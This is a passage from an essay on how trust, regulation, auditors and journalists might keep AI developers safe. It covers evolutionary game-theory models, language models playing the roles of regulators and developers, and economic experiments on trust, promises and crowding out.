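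In the bad outcome, people want regulation even though they know the officials are corrupt. With the numbers above, permits cut the net loss from businesses from 1 to 0.375 per person, because the bribes keep out the less productive half of the harmful businesses. Public demand for AI regulation is therefore weak evidence that people trust the regulators, since they may trust developers even less.

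Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries and found more regulation where people trusted each other less. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business. The pattern did not hold among poor countries. A correlation also cannot establish whether distrust leads to regulation or the reverse, though Aghion and colleagues argue that both happen.

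Their model also gives a reason to doubt that trust will appear once a government loosens its controls. If a society with too few civic people moves from central planning to a regulated market, new opportunities for bribery make being uncivic more profitable. Suppose that half the people are civic, nine in ten children inherit their parents' attitude, and the rest choose to be uncivic. The civic share then falls to 45% in the next generation and about 40% in the one after. Aghion and colleagues report survey evidence from former socialist countries that fits this prediction.

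Economists disagree about whether regulation replaces trust or supports it. Carlin, Dorobantu and Viswanathan (2009), in *Public trust, the law, and financial investment*, find that the answer depends on the value of social capital, roughly the networks and norms that make people trustworthy. When social capital is valuable, regulation and trust are substitutes, and more regulation may reduce investment and growth. When it is less valuable, they may be complements, so that more of one goes with more of the other. Simpson argues that they are complements, because he thinks a culture of distrust undermines law. If law could simply replace trust, it would sustain itself once somebody had set it up.

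Much of the difference between the two formal models above comes from how the officials behave. In Aghion and colleagues' model, officials lose nothing by taking bribes, so regulation spreads corruption. In the nested model, people who neglect the institution lose others' trust, so the institution strengthens cooperation. Whether regulating AI developers would support or erode public trust may therefore depend on whether the overseers have a reputation to lose.

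### What an AI overseer would need

The nested model shows that overseers can do their job without anyone compelling them, but not that penalties for developers are unnecessary. In the main example, half of what the institution produces is a penalty for cheating, and the Japanese detectives could fine offenders on the spot.

Lie-Panis and colleagues do allow for an institution that only monitors, which is closer to the auditors in the White House accord. In their example where reciprocating costs 0.3, raising the chance of being seen from 25% to 75% lowers the patience needed from 1.2 to 0.4, without any penalty. If reciprocating costs 0.8, the same monitoring still leaves the patience needed at an impossible 1.07, but adding a penalty of 0.3 lowers it to 0.78. Publicity might therefore be enough for a developer when safety is cheap, while expensive precautions, such as delaying a major release,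 could also require penalties or rewards.

The model assumes that an overseer's duty is less demanding and more visible than the conduct it polices. AI oversight is more likely to violate this assumption than any other. If people saw only 10% of contributions in the example instead of 75%, the patience needed to contribute would rise from 0.13 to 1, and the institution would collapse. Lie-Panis describes aviation as a chain that runs from thousands of mechanics up to the elected officials who answer for the national authority, with fewer and more visible people at each level. A board committee at an AI company also has few members, but outsiders cannot judge its work if it publishes nothing.

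Excessive leniency is also harder to see than excessive strictness. A villager who had to pay an unfair fine would complain about the detective, but one whom the detective let off would keep quiet. Similarly, a developer will object to an overly strict auditor but has no reason to expose an overly lenient one. To be trusted as diligent, an auditor would have to publish evidence of its diligence, such as how long it had access to the model, which tests it ran and what the company refused to show.

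The public must also agree on what counts as neglect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay draws on work by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, who argue that scattered people can punish wrongdoing together only if they share a way of classifying it. If half the public thinks two weeks of testing is thorough and half thinks it is a sham, an auditor that stops after two weeks may lose little. Under the accord, the companies meet to set the standards themselves, so they could end up deciding what counts as neglect by their own auditors.

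Testing advanced AI systems thoroughly is also expensive. An overseer can still afford to be diligent if somebody else covers the cost, but it matters who pays. *Institutions of public judgment established* (2024) considers an institution whose members spend effort judging others and announcing the results. Because everyone benefits from the information, society may be willing to support the members from a common fund, which the paper calls a tax. An auditor that depends on the developer's fees is instead in a position like that of credit rating agencies. In the nested model, choosers reward honest contributors because they want to avoid being cheated, but a developer choosing its own auditor may prefer one that overlooks problems.

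Lie-Panis and colleagues leave for later work the possibility that people subvert the institution for their own gain. In their model, contributors can fail to pay but cannot sell a favourable report. An AI overseer could be tempted to shirk by the effort saved and by any future contract or job that a developer could offer. If these were worth more to the overseer than the public's trust, making its work visible might not keep it honest.

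An honest overseer also needs a way to influence developers. Its findings could reach customers who are ready to leave, or an authority that can impose a penalty. If they reach neither, the overseer is like the institution with an efficiency of 1/3. Its staff may work conscientiously, but developers have little more reason to be careful than before.

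## Models of users, developers and regulators

In several recent models, users, developers and regulators each change their behaviour in response to the others. The models use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing better.

In a typical model, 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators each follow a strategy, such as always cutting corners. They meet at random and receive payoffs that depend on what everyone in the meeting does. Occasionally, a player compares its payoff with that of another member of its group and may copy that member's strategy. In many of the runs below, it does so half of the time if their payoffs are equal, and about 60% of the time if the other's payoff is 4 higher. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. Strategies with higher payoffs tend to spread without any player having to work out the best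 move, and the modeller records which pattern of strategies the population spends most of its time in.

### Users who judge the regulator

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, built a model in which trusting simply means adopting an AI product. Each meeting involves one user, one developer and one regulator, with these payoffs:

- The user gains 4 from a safe product and nothing by staying away. An unsafe product may still be worth something to the user, or it may do harm.
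- The developer earns 4 if the user adopts its product. Making the product safe costs c_P = 0.5, whether or not anyone adopts it. If the user adopts an unsafe product, a regulator that is doing its job imposes a penalty of u = 1.5.
- The regulator receives 4 if the user adopts, for example from a tax on AI sales. Doing its job costs 0.5, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5.

The table shows what each party earns when the user adopts, assuming that an unsafe product costs the user 0.4.

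| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Works | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Shirks | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Works | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Shirks | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

The regulator earns more by shirking, whatever the developer does and whether or not the user adopts AI. If the user stays away, working costs the regulator 0.5 and brings in nothing. Once regulators shirk, developers can save the cost of safety by skipping it, without facing a penalty. A larger penalty would not help, because an idle regulator never imposes it. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it is still useful to them, and otherwise adopt nothing.

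One remedy is to pay regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they catch. Suppose that the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5 and that every user adopts. Working then benefits regulators only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and being safe benefits developers only while more than a third of regulators work. Once regulators have brought the share of unsafe developers below a third, they lose their reason to work, and unsafe developers return when too few regulators are working. In some of Alalawi and colleagues' runs, this cycle repeated indefinitely.

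Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, found a similar flaw in bounties for private auditors. In their model, a good auditor costs 1 more to run than a poor one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a poor auditor never does. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how careful to be. If they behave well under a good auditor, the auditor catches nobody, collects no bounty, and ends up 1 worse off than a poor one. Auditors learn not to invest in good methods, and companies stay unsafe.

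Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor 1.2 and taking the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. If companies act safely only under good auditors, a good auditor ends up 0.2 better off than a poor one, which loses its payment. The scheme relies on a government to make audits compulsory and watch for incidents, so it cannot show what auditors would do without one. It also worked less well with about ten AI companies than with the 50 in the main runs, and only a handful of companies build frontier models.

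Public trust can give a regulator an incentive to do its job if users withdraw that trust when it shirks. Alalawi and colleagues tested this in a model where users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation, which the model assumes everyone knows. Under this rule, a regulator that shirks earns a payoff of 0 instead of 4, while one that does its job earns 3.5 if developers are safe. Unlike a reward for catching offenders, this incentive remains when developers behave safely. In the runs where regulation cost 0.5, conditional trust could produce wide adoption, safe products and diligent regulators, even without such a reward. The journal version, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2026), reports the same result.

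The payoffs also allow good regulation to emerge when all regulators start out bad. Users who insist on a good regulator lose nothing at that stage, because they don't adopt AI, so they can become more common by chance. Once they make up more than about one in seven users, a regulator gains by doing its job even if every developer is still unsafe.

But conditional trust fails if regulation costs 5. Adoption brings the regulator only 4, which is all that users can withhold. A diligent regulator would therefore lose 1 even if everyone adopted and every developer was safe, so it does better by shirking. If unsafe AI is still mildly useful, conditional trust also does some harm in this case, because users who wait for a good regulator go without the AI. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier AI, since evaluators need expensive computing power and compete with developers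 for expert staff.

The developer's incentives are different. By making its product safe, it gains

−c_P + uxz

where x is the share of users who adopt and z is the share of regulators that work. If everyone else cooperates, this comes to −0.5 + 1.5, or 1. With no punishment, u is zero and the developer loses 0.5 by being safe, whatever users and regulators do. Conditional trust does not change this, because users respond to the regulator's record and ignore the developer's. In this model, trust disciplines the regulator, but only the regulator's penalties discipline the developer.

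The result therefore supports the claim that trust can give enforcers a reason to work, as in the nested model based on Japanese forest villages, but not the stronger claim that trust can replace enforcement. Whether trust gives enforcers that reason depends on how the regulator is funded. An agency with a fixed budget would lose nothing if users stayed away, unless their distrust influenced the politicians who set the budget.

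### Journalists who investigate developers

Users also need a way to learn who is doing a good job. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth group to the model, journalists and other commentators who tell users whether to adopt a product. A commentator can either investigate a developer at a cost of c_I and always reach the right verdict, or guess at no cost and be wrong with probability p_w. It gains b_I in reputation for a right verdict and loses c_w for a wrong one, but only if users follow its advice.

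If a share y of users follow commentators, the reason to investigate works out as follows.

1. A commentator who investigates earns yb_I − c_I.
2. One who guesses earns y[(1 − p_w)b_I − p_w c_w].
3. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives yp_w(b_I + c_w) − c_I.

When all users follow commentators, investigating pays if:

c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w)

Investigating prevents a mistake with probability p_w. A commentator who makes a mistake misses the credit for being right and suffers the damage from being wrong. For example, if guesses are wrong half the time, and a right verdict earns 5 while a wrong one loses 1, the commentator will investigate if the cost is below 3. If only a tenth of users pay attention, the cost must be below 0.3.

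Developers then have a reason to be safe even without a penalty. If all commentators investigate and all users follow them, a safe developer earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, while an unsafe one finds no users and earns nothing. Regulators stay idle, because working would still cost them money and achieve nothing. The outcome is stable if investigating pays and safety costs less than the developer earns from adoption. This trust-based equilibrium for developers was impossible in Alalawi and colleagues' model. It is possible here because users can refuse the products of a particular unsafe developer.

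If commentators investigate regulators instead, users no longer know which developers are safe, and safe development again requires a penalty larger than c_P. A journalist who reports on a company's testing therefore does more to replace enforcement than one who reports on its regulator.

If unsafe AI harms users, a bad outcome is also stable, in which commentators guess, users ignore them, developers cut corners and regulators do nothing. A commentator who started to investigate would do the extra work without an audience, and a user who started to listen would hear only guesses.

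Balabanova and colleagues assume that the public eventually learns whether each verdict was right, which is doubtful for AI safety because skipped tests rarely have visible results. If readers learn the truth about one verdict in ten, the journalist in the example has a reason to investigate only when doing so costs less than 0.3, even if every user follows the advice.

The chance that a guess is wrong is also fixed in the model, but in practice it would fall as developers became safer. A journalist who calls every developer safe without investigating is wrong only about the unsafe ones. If 5% are unsafe, investigating again is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.3. Good journalism could therefore become unprofitable by making developers safer, much as regulation does when regulators are funded by bounties.

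Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, removed regulators altogether and made users pay for reliable news. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow free media whose verdicts are no better than a coin toss, or pay for media that are right with probability q. By being safe, a developer raises its chance of a good verdict in the reliable media from 1 − q to q. This pays only if the share of users who follow those media is greater than

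c/[(2q − 1)b]

where c is the cost of safety and b is what the developer earns from adoption. The table uses b = 4 and c = 0.5, as above.

| Accuracy of reliable media | Share of users who must follow them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 55% | impossible |

A small, well-informed audience is enough to sustain cooperation if the media are accurate, but no audience is large enough if the media are barely more accurate than chance. In the simulations, cooperation collapsed when the media were too unreliable, or when safety or reliable news cost too much.

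Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give real examples of companies that responded to bad publicity. In May 2024 Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and Google improved the feature after the story spread. After Vox reported on contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI dropped the clauses. These cases show that publicity can change what a company does, but users could see the glue advice for themselves, and removing the clauses did not delay a product. Neither case shows whether reporters could detect a shortened safety test, or whether their reports would make a company give up its lead.

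Developers are safe only because enough users pay for the news, but once every developer is safe, each user would do better not to pay. A user who adopts every product then earns 4. One who follows media that are 90% accurate wrongly avoids a tenth of the products and earns 3.6, minus the price of the news.

### Trust as checking less

Adoption is a crude measure of trust, since someone may use a chatbot every day and verify every answer. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, instead define trust as checking on a partner less often, which saves time and effort. In their simulations of repeated dealings between two equals, trust helped cooperation most when cheating was very tempting. It also helped when players made occasional mistakes, because a partner who wasn't checking overlooked some of them instead of retaliating.

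Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, applied this definition to AI. In their model, a user and a developer deal with each other for ten rounds. The developer is either always safe or always unsafe. The user follows one of five strategies:

- always adopt and never check;
- never adopt;
- check every round, and adopt only if the developer was safe in the round before;
- check every round until the developer has been safe three times running, then check only a quarter of the time;
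- check every round until the developer has been unsafe three times running, then stay away and check only a quarter of the time.

In Bashir and colleagues' model, a user gains 4 per round from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 per round from a user who adopts its product, and making the product safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5. The regulator is not a player, but an unsafe developer receives a fixed punishment whenever a user adopts its product. Bashir and colleagues found three simple outcomes that can be stable.

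| Outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe AI harms users |
| Everyone adopts without checking, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe AI still benefits users, and the punishment is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Everyone adopts without checking, and developers are safe | The punishment is larger than the cost of safety |

Blind trust therefore keeps developers safe only if punishment does the work.

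In the more interesting runs, the punishment was 0.1, well below the safety cost of 0.5, so developers would be safe only if users checked on them. All the strategies were equally common at the start. When the cost of checking was low, developers quickly became safe, and the most common users were those who stop adopting after repeated bad experiences. When each check cost 0.5, the population cycled. Users stopped checking once developers were safe, developers began to skip safety measures, and more watchful users then became common again. When each check cost 1, most users at first adopted without checking. Developers exploited them, adoption collapsed and developers stayed unsafe.

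Bashir and colleagues conclude that AI will be both safe and widely used only if checking is easy and punishment is sufficient. We can also use their payoffs to work out what would happen without punishment. Let k be the share of users who check every round, and suppose everyone else adopts without checking.

1. A safe developer earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 per round from every user.
2. An unsafe developer earns 4 per round from users who don't check. Those who check adopt once and then leave, so they bring in 4 over ten rounds, or 0.4 per round.
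3. Safety pays if 3.5 ≥ 4(1 − k) + 0.4k, which means that k must be at least 0.5/3.6, or 13.9%.

For a safety cost c, revenue b and r rounds, the general formula is:

k ≥ c/[b(1 − 1/r)]

If about 14% of users check on a developer, they can keep it safe for everybody without any authority. This share is slightly higher than the 12.5% of its business that the developer must stand to lose to stay safe, because users who check still buy once before they leave. A punishment of 0.1 would lower the required share only to 11.4%, while a punishment of 0.5 would make checking unnecessary.

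A larger share of users must check if problems take longer to discover. If users who check need five rounds to notice that a product is unsafe, at least 25% of users must check. If they need nine of the ten rounds, the developer does better by being unsafe even if everyone checks.

The harder problem is that each user gains by leaving the checking to others. One user among many thousands has almost no effect on whether a developer is safe, so checking has to benefit that user directly. Checking a safe developer costs money and achieves nothing. If the developer is unsafe, a user who checks loses 0.8 once instead of ten times, which saves an average of 0.72 per round. Checking every round is therefore better than adopting without checking only if the share of unsafe developers is greater than the cost of a check divided by 0.72. That threshold is 28% if a check costs 0.2 and 69% if it costs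 0.5. If a check costs 1, checking is never worthwhile.

Without punishment, a market in which every developer is safe cannot last if users care only about their own payoffs. Users would stop checking, and once fewer than 14% still did, developers would start cutting corners. Users can reduce the problem by checking only occasionally. If checking lowers a user's payoff by 0.2, checking less often after three safe rounds is better for users than adopting without any checks once about 15% of developers are unsafe. But users still have no selfish reason to check unless some developers are unsafe.

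Occasional checks are also easier to exploit. Bashir and colleagues leave out developers that change their conduct, but Perret and colleagues include players who behave well until they have won their partner's trust and then cheat. Suppose a developer is safe for the first three of ten rounds and unsafe for the other seven. Users who relax after three rounds and then check a quarter of the time will adopt its unsafe product about 3.5 times on average before they leave. Without punishment, developers then do better by being safe only if about 25% of users check in this way and the rest adopt blindly. Real developers can change their conduct like this, for example by testing their early models carefully and then rushing a later one.

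Bashir and colleagues also replaced copying with reinforcement learning, so that simulated users and developers learned from their own trial and error. These populations stayed safe at higher checking costs than those that copied. When players tried a random strategy 1% of the time, many developers were still safe at a checking cost of 1, but nearly all were unsafe at a cost of 2. When players did so 10% of the time, 56% of developers were safe even at a cost of 2. Experimenting keeps some users checking after checking no longer benefits them. Hobbyists, academics and campaigners who test AI systems out of curiosity or conviction might have a similar effect in the real world.

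A shared checker could also reduce the burden on users. If one organisation tests a model and publishes the results, users need only read them and act on them. Fourteen per cent of users would still have to be willing to leave. Somebody would also have to pay the organisation, and users would have to trust its reports.

### Language models as players

Some of the same researchers have replaced the simulated copiers with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave Alalawi and colleagues' payoffs to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to Mistral Large. In each game, three copies of one model played the user, the developer and the regulator, without communicating. Games lasted either one round or ten. Buscemi and colleagues varied the cost of regulation, the harm from unsafe AI and the reward for catching unsafe developers.

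GPT-4o and Mistral Large reacted in opposite ways to conditional trust, where users' adoption depends on the regulator's reputation. In single games, GPT-4o's users adopted more under conditional trust, and its developers and regulators cooperated more, even when regulation cost 5, where the evolutionary model predicts failure. Mistral Large often cooperated when users trusted unconditionally, but under conditional trust its users mostly refused to adopt, its developers were unsafe and its regulators shirked. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered.

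Buscemi and colleagues also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator. In most of these games, users did not adopt AI, developers acted unsafely and regulators shirked. This happened even with GPT-4o, which had cooperated under the same payoffs when no player had a personality. A one-sentence description of a player could therefore affect behavior more than the incentives under study.

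Balabanova and colleagues ran single games with the same two language models and added a commentator. The results matched their theory more closely when commentators investigated developers than when they investigated regulators. In the first case, commentators investigated provided the reputational reward was high enough, developers were mostly safe, and regulators did nothing. In the second, regulators still mostly shirked, which the theory had not predicted.

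The instructions may have confused the players. They describe the developer's choices as developing quickly or taking a cautious approach, in that order, but "Option A" in the list of payoffs is the cautious approach. The order is also reversed for the regulator and the user. A player that assumed Option A was the first choice described would have misunderstood its own move.

Even with clearer instructions, these games would be weak evidence about companies. A language model that plays a developer has no investors to satisfy and loses nothing if its imaginary users leave. Its answers partly reflect the text about AI companies and regulators in its training data, and Buscemi and colleagues suggest this as a reason for some of GPT-4o's choices. Because one model plays every role, the players also share its tendencies. Buscemi and colleagues warn that choosing a different language model can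 change the results as much as choosing a different group of people for an experiment. The games are better evidence of how these two language models behave when asked to play a regulator.

### What the models leave out

In all three main models, the public can discipline a developer only by no longer using its product. Real developers also depend on investors, employees and business partners, who may leave or protest for their own reasons. Users in the models also cannot switch to a safer rival, a limitation that Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge. If switching were easy, an unsafe developer would lose more when it lost users' trust, but the same competition could speed up a race between developers, and these models largely leave out such races. A 2026 review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, lists as an open question whether users' trust slows risky AI races or accelerates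 them.

The models also assume that unsafe AI harms the person who uses it, so they leave out victims who don't use it. Under the payoffs above, an AI system that helps a criminal attack a hospital would count as a good product, and users who checked it would have no reason to leave.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community in which the harm does fall on others. Villagers choose between a genie that seeks their approval and one that tries to limit harm across the whole village, but is slower and sometimes refuses. The careful genie can win, but only if villagers recognise failures, tell each other about them and give weight to other people's experience. Enough of them must also switch before the village's shared resources run out. Even then, the village may become locked into a genie whose idea of harm differs from its own. Trust could therefore protect outsiders under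 some conditions, but these require much more than a customer's wish to avoid a bad product.

A further weakness is that the modellers chose their numbers rather than measured them. Safety costs an eighth of revenue in the main examples, and nobody has shown that this is right for a frontier developer. In the calculation without punishment, 14% of users must check if safety costs 0.5, 56% if it costs 2 and 83% if it costs 3. Above 3.6, no amount of checking is enough. The formulas are therefore more useful than the percentages, because they show what needs to be measured: the cost of safety, the business a developer could lose, how quickly users discover problems and how many of them check.

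The three models do not independently confirm one another, because The Anh Han of Teesside University is an author of all three and they share the same basic structure. They also describe large populations that learn by copying, whereas the heads of a few frontier companies know each other and plan ahead. A company that expected users to stop checking could wait for that moment rather than find it by trial and error.

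In these models, trust affects a developer's behavior only through profits. A user's trust brings in revenue, but it doesn't make the people who run the company feel obliged to deserve it. If being trusted made people behave better even when nobody was checking, fewer than 14% of users might be enough. If they mainly used trust to identify whom they could exploit, the models would be too optimistic.

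## Experiments with people: does being trusted make people trustworthy?

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995) that being trusted can make people behave better. Most people want others to think well of them. Someone who openly relies on you shows that they think well of you, or might come to, and you lose that if you let them down. You may also lose the good opinion of anyone watching. Being trusted therefore gives you a reason to be trustworthy, even if no money is at stake.

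Pettit distinguishes this motive, which he calls trust-responsiveness, from honesty or loyalty. An honest person returns a borrowed book because it belongs to someone else, while a trust-responsive person returns it to keep the lender's good opinion. Pettit considers trust cunning because it gets good conduct out of a rather vain desire. *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, 2007) gives the example of Oliver Twist's distress that Mr Brownlow, who trusted him, will hear that Oliver stole his books.

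If Pettit is right, trust could keep some developers careful even when they would gain by shirking. But the wish for esteem gives developers little reason to run a safety test if they are sure nobody will find out they skipped it, because they will keep everyone's good opinion either way. Guilt or a desire to keep their word might still lead them to run it.

### Trust between strangers

Economists study these motives in experiments where people can betray each other for real money, which gives stronger evidence than games between language models. The best-known design comes from *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995), by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe. A sender has $10 and can give any part of it to a stranger in another room. The experimenters triple whatever the sender gives, and the receiver decides how much to return. A selfish receiver would return nothing, so a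 sender who expected selfishness would keep the $10.

The pairs played only once, under a procedure that EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes as guaranteeing complete anonymity, so nobody could earn a reputation. Senders still gave an average of $5.16, and receivers returned an average of $4.66. Nearly half the receivers returned more than their partner had sent.

Many strangers are therefore trustworthy when they have nothing to gain by it, but senders still lost about 50 cents on average. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) reports that later experiments repeated this result, and quotes a survey's conclusion that the return to trust is "around zero". When other experimenters presented the game differently and prompted people to think strategically, senders gave no less.

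Berg and colleagues also showed a second group of players what the first group had done. This time receivers returned more than senders had given, $6.46 against $5.36. A public record of other people's conduct might therefore help strangers settle on a better pattern, but the evidence for this is weaker. *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies* repeated the treatment and added further sessions, in which players saw the history of the previous session. Behaviour became more uniform, but the patterns were weaker and more mixed than in the original.

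None of this shows that trust caused the good conduct, since generous receivers might have returned money however little anyone trusted them. To test Pettit's argument, experimenters have to look at what people believe others expect of them.

### Living up to expectations, or down to them

Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo tested this with 80 people, mostly students, at Oxford in 2001. A truster decided whether to trust a partner, who decided at the same time whether to fulfil that trust. If the truster trusted and the partner fulfilled, both gained £3. If the partner betrayed the truster, the partner gained £4.50 and the truster lost £3. Before choosing, each truster stated how likely they thought the partner was to fulfil. The partner saw the average of the other trusters' answers and then guessed what their own truster had said.

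The experimenters ran three versions, which differed only in what happened if the truster declined to trust. The last two columns of the table give the estimated share of partners who would fulfil if they thought the truster had no confidence in them, and the share who would if they thought the truster had complete confidence.

| If the truster declines | Partners who fulfilled | With no perceived confidence | With complete perceived confidence |
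|---|---|---|---|
| Truster gets nothing, partner gets £3 | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Both get nothing | 40% | 21% | 70% |
| Truster loses £1.50, partner gets nothing | 52% | 21% | 92% |

About a fifth of people would honour someone's trust even if they thought nobody expected it. Believing they were trusted made the rest much more likely to do so, but only if they gained from being trusted. It had no effect on partners who would have received £3 anyway. By analogy, a developer's staff might feel some obligation to customers whose business they need, but less to bystanders whose goodwill earns the company nothing.

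People who had already decided to behave well may have assumed that others expected it of them. Bacharach and colleagues reply that this would have produced the same link between belief and conduct in every version. Their argument is reasonable, but a stronger test is to change what people know about the other side's expectations and see whether they act differently.

Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2009), in *Is mistrust self-fulfilling?*, ran such a test with MBA students at Northwestern University. A sender could keep $50 or pass it on. If the sender passed it on, the receiver got $150 and could return any amount. Fifty-two students played the receiver twice, first knowing nothing about the sender's expectations, and then after learning that the sender expected back either less than $10 or more than $70.

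The 24 receivers who faced low expectations cut their average return from $53.75 to $40.63. The 28 who faced high expectations raised theirs from $52.14 to $58.29, but this increase was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that distrust lowered returns is therefore clearer than the evidence that trust raised them. This may be partly because receivers had little room to improve, since most treated an even split of $75 as the most they could owe and over a third returned exactly that much.

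Public cynicism could therefore help keep AI developers in the bad equilibrium where everyone expects them to take shortcuts, because developers who took shortcuts would no longer feel that they were letting anyone down.

Not every experiment finds this effect. In 2008 work that Reuben and colleagues discuss, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues also told receivers what senders expected, but found no significant link between those expectations and what receivers returned. Reuben and colleagues suspect that the procedure made receivers doubt the stated expectations. That may be right, but a developer has at least as much reason to doubt what the public says, since people tell pollsters one thing and do another.

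### Promises

AI companies have accepted the public's trust and have also made promises. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied promises in a game where one player could not detect whether the other had shirked, which makes the study unusually relevant to AI safety.

Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played the roles of employer and worker. If the employer declined to hire, each received $5. If the employer hired, the worker could either shirk, which gave the worker $14 and the employer nothing, or make an effort and receive $10. When the worker made an effort, a die roll gave the employer a five-in-six chance of $12 and a one-in-six chance of nothing. An employer who got nothing therefore could not tell shirking from bad luck.

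When workers could first send the employer a handwritten note, 67% chose to make the effort, compared with 44% when they couldn't. Employers also hired more often, so the share of pairs in which the employer hired and the worker made an effort rose from 20% to 50%. In another version, each side received $7 if the employer declined to hire, which made hiring less attractive. Notes still raised the share of workers who made an effort, from 25% to 49%.

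Across both versions, 79% of workers who wrote a promise made the effort, compared with 33% of those who did not. This gap may overstate the effect of promising, because honest people may be more willing to promise. The comparison between groups that could and could not send notes avoids that problem.

When the employer sent the worker a note, 39% of workers made the effort, slightly fewer than when no messages were sent. Being told that someone was counting on them had less effect on workers than making a promise themselves, which is a problem for Pettit's argument.

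Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt. Effort earns the employer $10 on average. If the worker thinks that the employer is confident of effort to degree τ, a number between 0 and 1, the employer expects 10τ dollars and is disappointed by that amount if the worker shirks. Let γ be what each dollar of disappointment costs the worker in guilt. The worker then makes the effort if:

14 − 10γτ < 10, or γτ > 0.4

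A worker who thinks the employer is 80% confident makes the effort if γ is above 0.5. At 40% confidence, γ must be above 1. On this account, a promise helps because it raises the employer's confidence and the worker knows it.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, showed that this cannot be the full explanation. In an experiment with 192 students in Jena, pairs exchanged messages before one member of each pair faced the same choice between effort and shirking, with the payoffs in euros. Before choosing, half of these decision-makers got a new partner. They knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, but the new partner did not know a switch had happened. Someone who had received a promise therefore had the same expectations whether or not the person who made it had been replaced.

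People who had made a promise and stayed with the same partner made the effort 73% of the time. The rate was 54% among those who had made a promise but were then switched to a partner who had received a promise from someone else, although they believed that this partner's expectations were about as high. When the new partner had received no promise, the rate was 52%, so someone else's promise made almost no difference. People seem to feel bound by their own promise to a particular person, and not only by a wish to avoid disappointing someone.

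Further experiments support this reading. When researchers repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's game but hid each person's choices even from the experimenters, the results did not differ significantly from the original, so the wish to impress an onlooker does not explain them. In another variant, some players' notes were never delivered. Among those players, 39% of those who had made a promise proved trustworthy, compared with 11% of those who had not, although honest people may again have been more likely to promise.

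This evidence is encouraging about AI companies in that some people keep promises nobody could catch them breaking, which the purely financial models rule out. But the chief executives who signed the White House accord will not run most of the tests, and some of them will eventually hand over to successors. In Vanberg's terms, the testers and successors would inherit somebody else's promise.

### When control makes people behave worse

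If people respond to trust, supervising them might do harm because they may take it as a sign that they are not trusted. Economists call this crowding out, because an outside incentive displaces the person's own motive. Crowding out would be a serious argument against regulating developers who already mean well.

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes an experiment in which people gave less, on average, when they were required to give a minimum. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give some to another, the principal, who received two points for each one given. The principal could either impose a minimum or leave the agent free. When the available minimum was 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if left free, but only about 12 if the principal imposed it. Most agents who gave less when the minimum was imposed said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

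However, a minimum of 20 points raised the average gift from about 17 to about 25. Agents still resented the minimum, but the extra points it forced the least generous to give exceeded the points the others held back. The experiment is therefore evidence against weak controls, but it gives little support to the idea that control in general does harm.

Even the case against weak controls looks less convincing after replication. In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the treatments with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 people. They still found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to make control unprofitable. Other experimenters, who let players first reach an informal agreement, reproduced the original effect but found that it disappeared when the minimum bound both players.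 A safety rule that applies to every AI company might similarly cause less resentment than one aimed at a single company, since it wouldn't single anyone out for distrust.

Enforcement can also do harm by changing whom people are willing to deal with. Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck examined this in *More Order with Less Law* (2001), using a model and a laboratory experiment in which one player decides whether to enter a contract and the other decides whether to honour it. People honoured contracts when the chance of enforcement was high and came to do so when it was low, but they honoured them least when the chance was in between.

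Their explanation is that when enforcement is unlikely, people enter contracts only with partners they have reason to trust, so trustworthy people get the business and trustworthiness spreads. When enforcement is very likely, even selfish people keep their agreements. When it is moderately likely, people feel safe enough to stop choosing their partners carefully, but the law is too weak to deter those who cheat. For AI, the danger would be an official-looking audit that reassures customers without catching anyone.

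### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had audits of roughly this kind. Its regulator required heavily polluting plants to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions every year. Auditors had professional reputations and could lose their licence for false reports, but a plant could replace an auditor whose readings it disliked.

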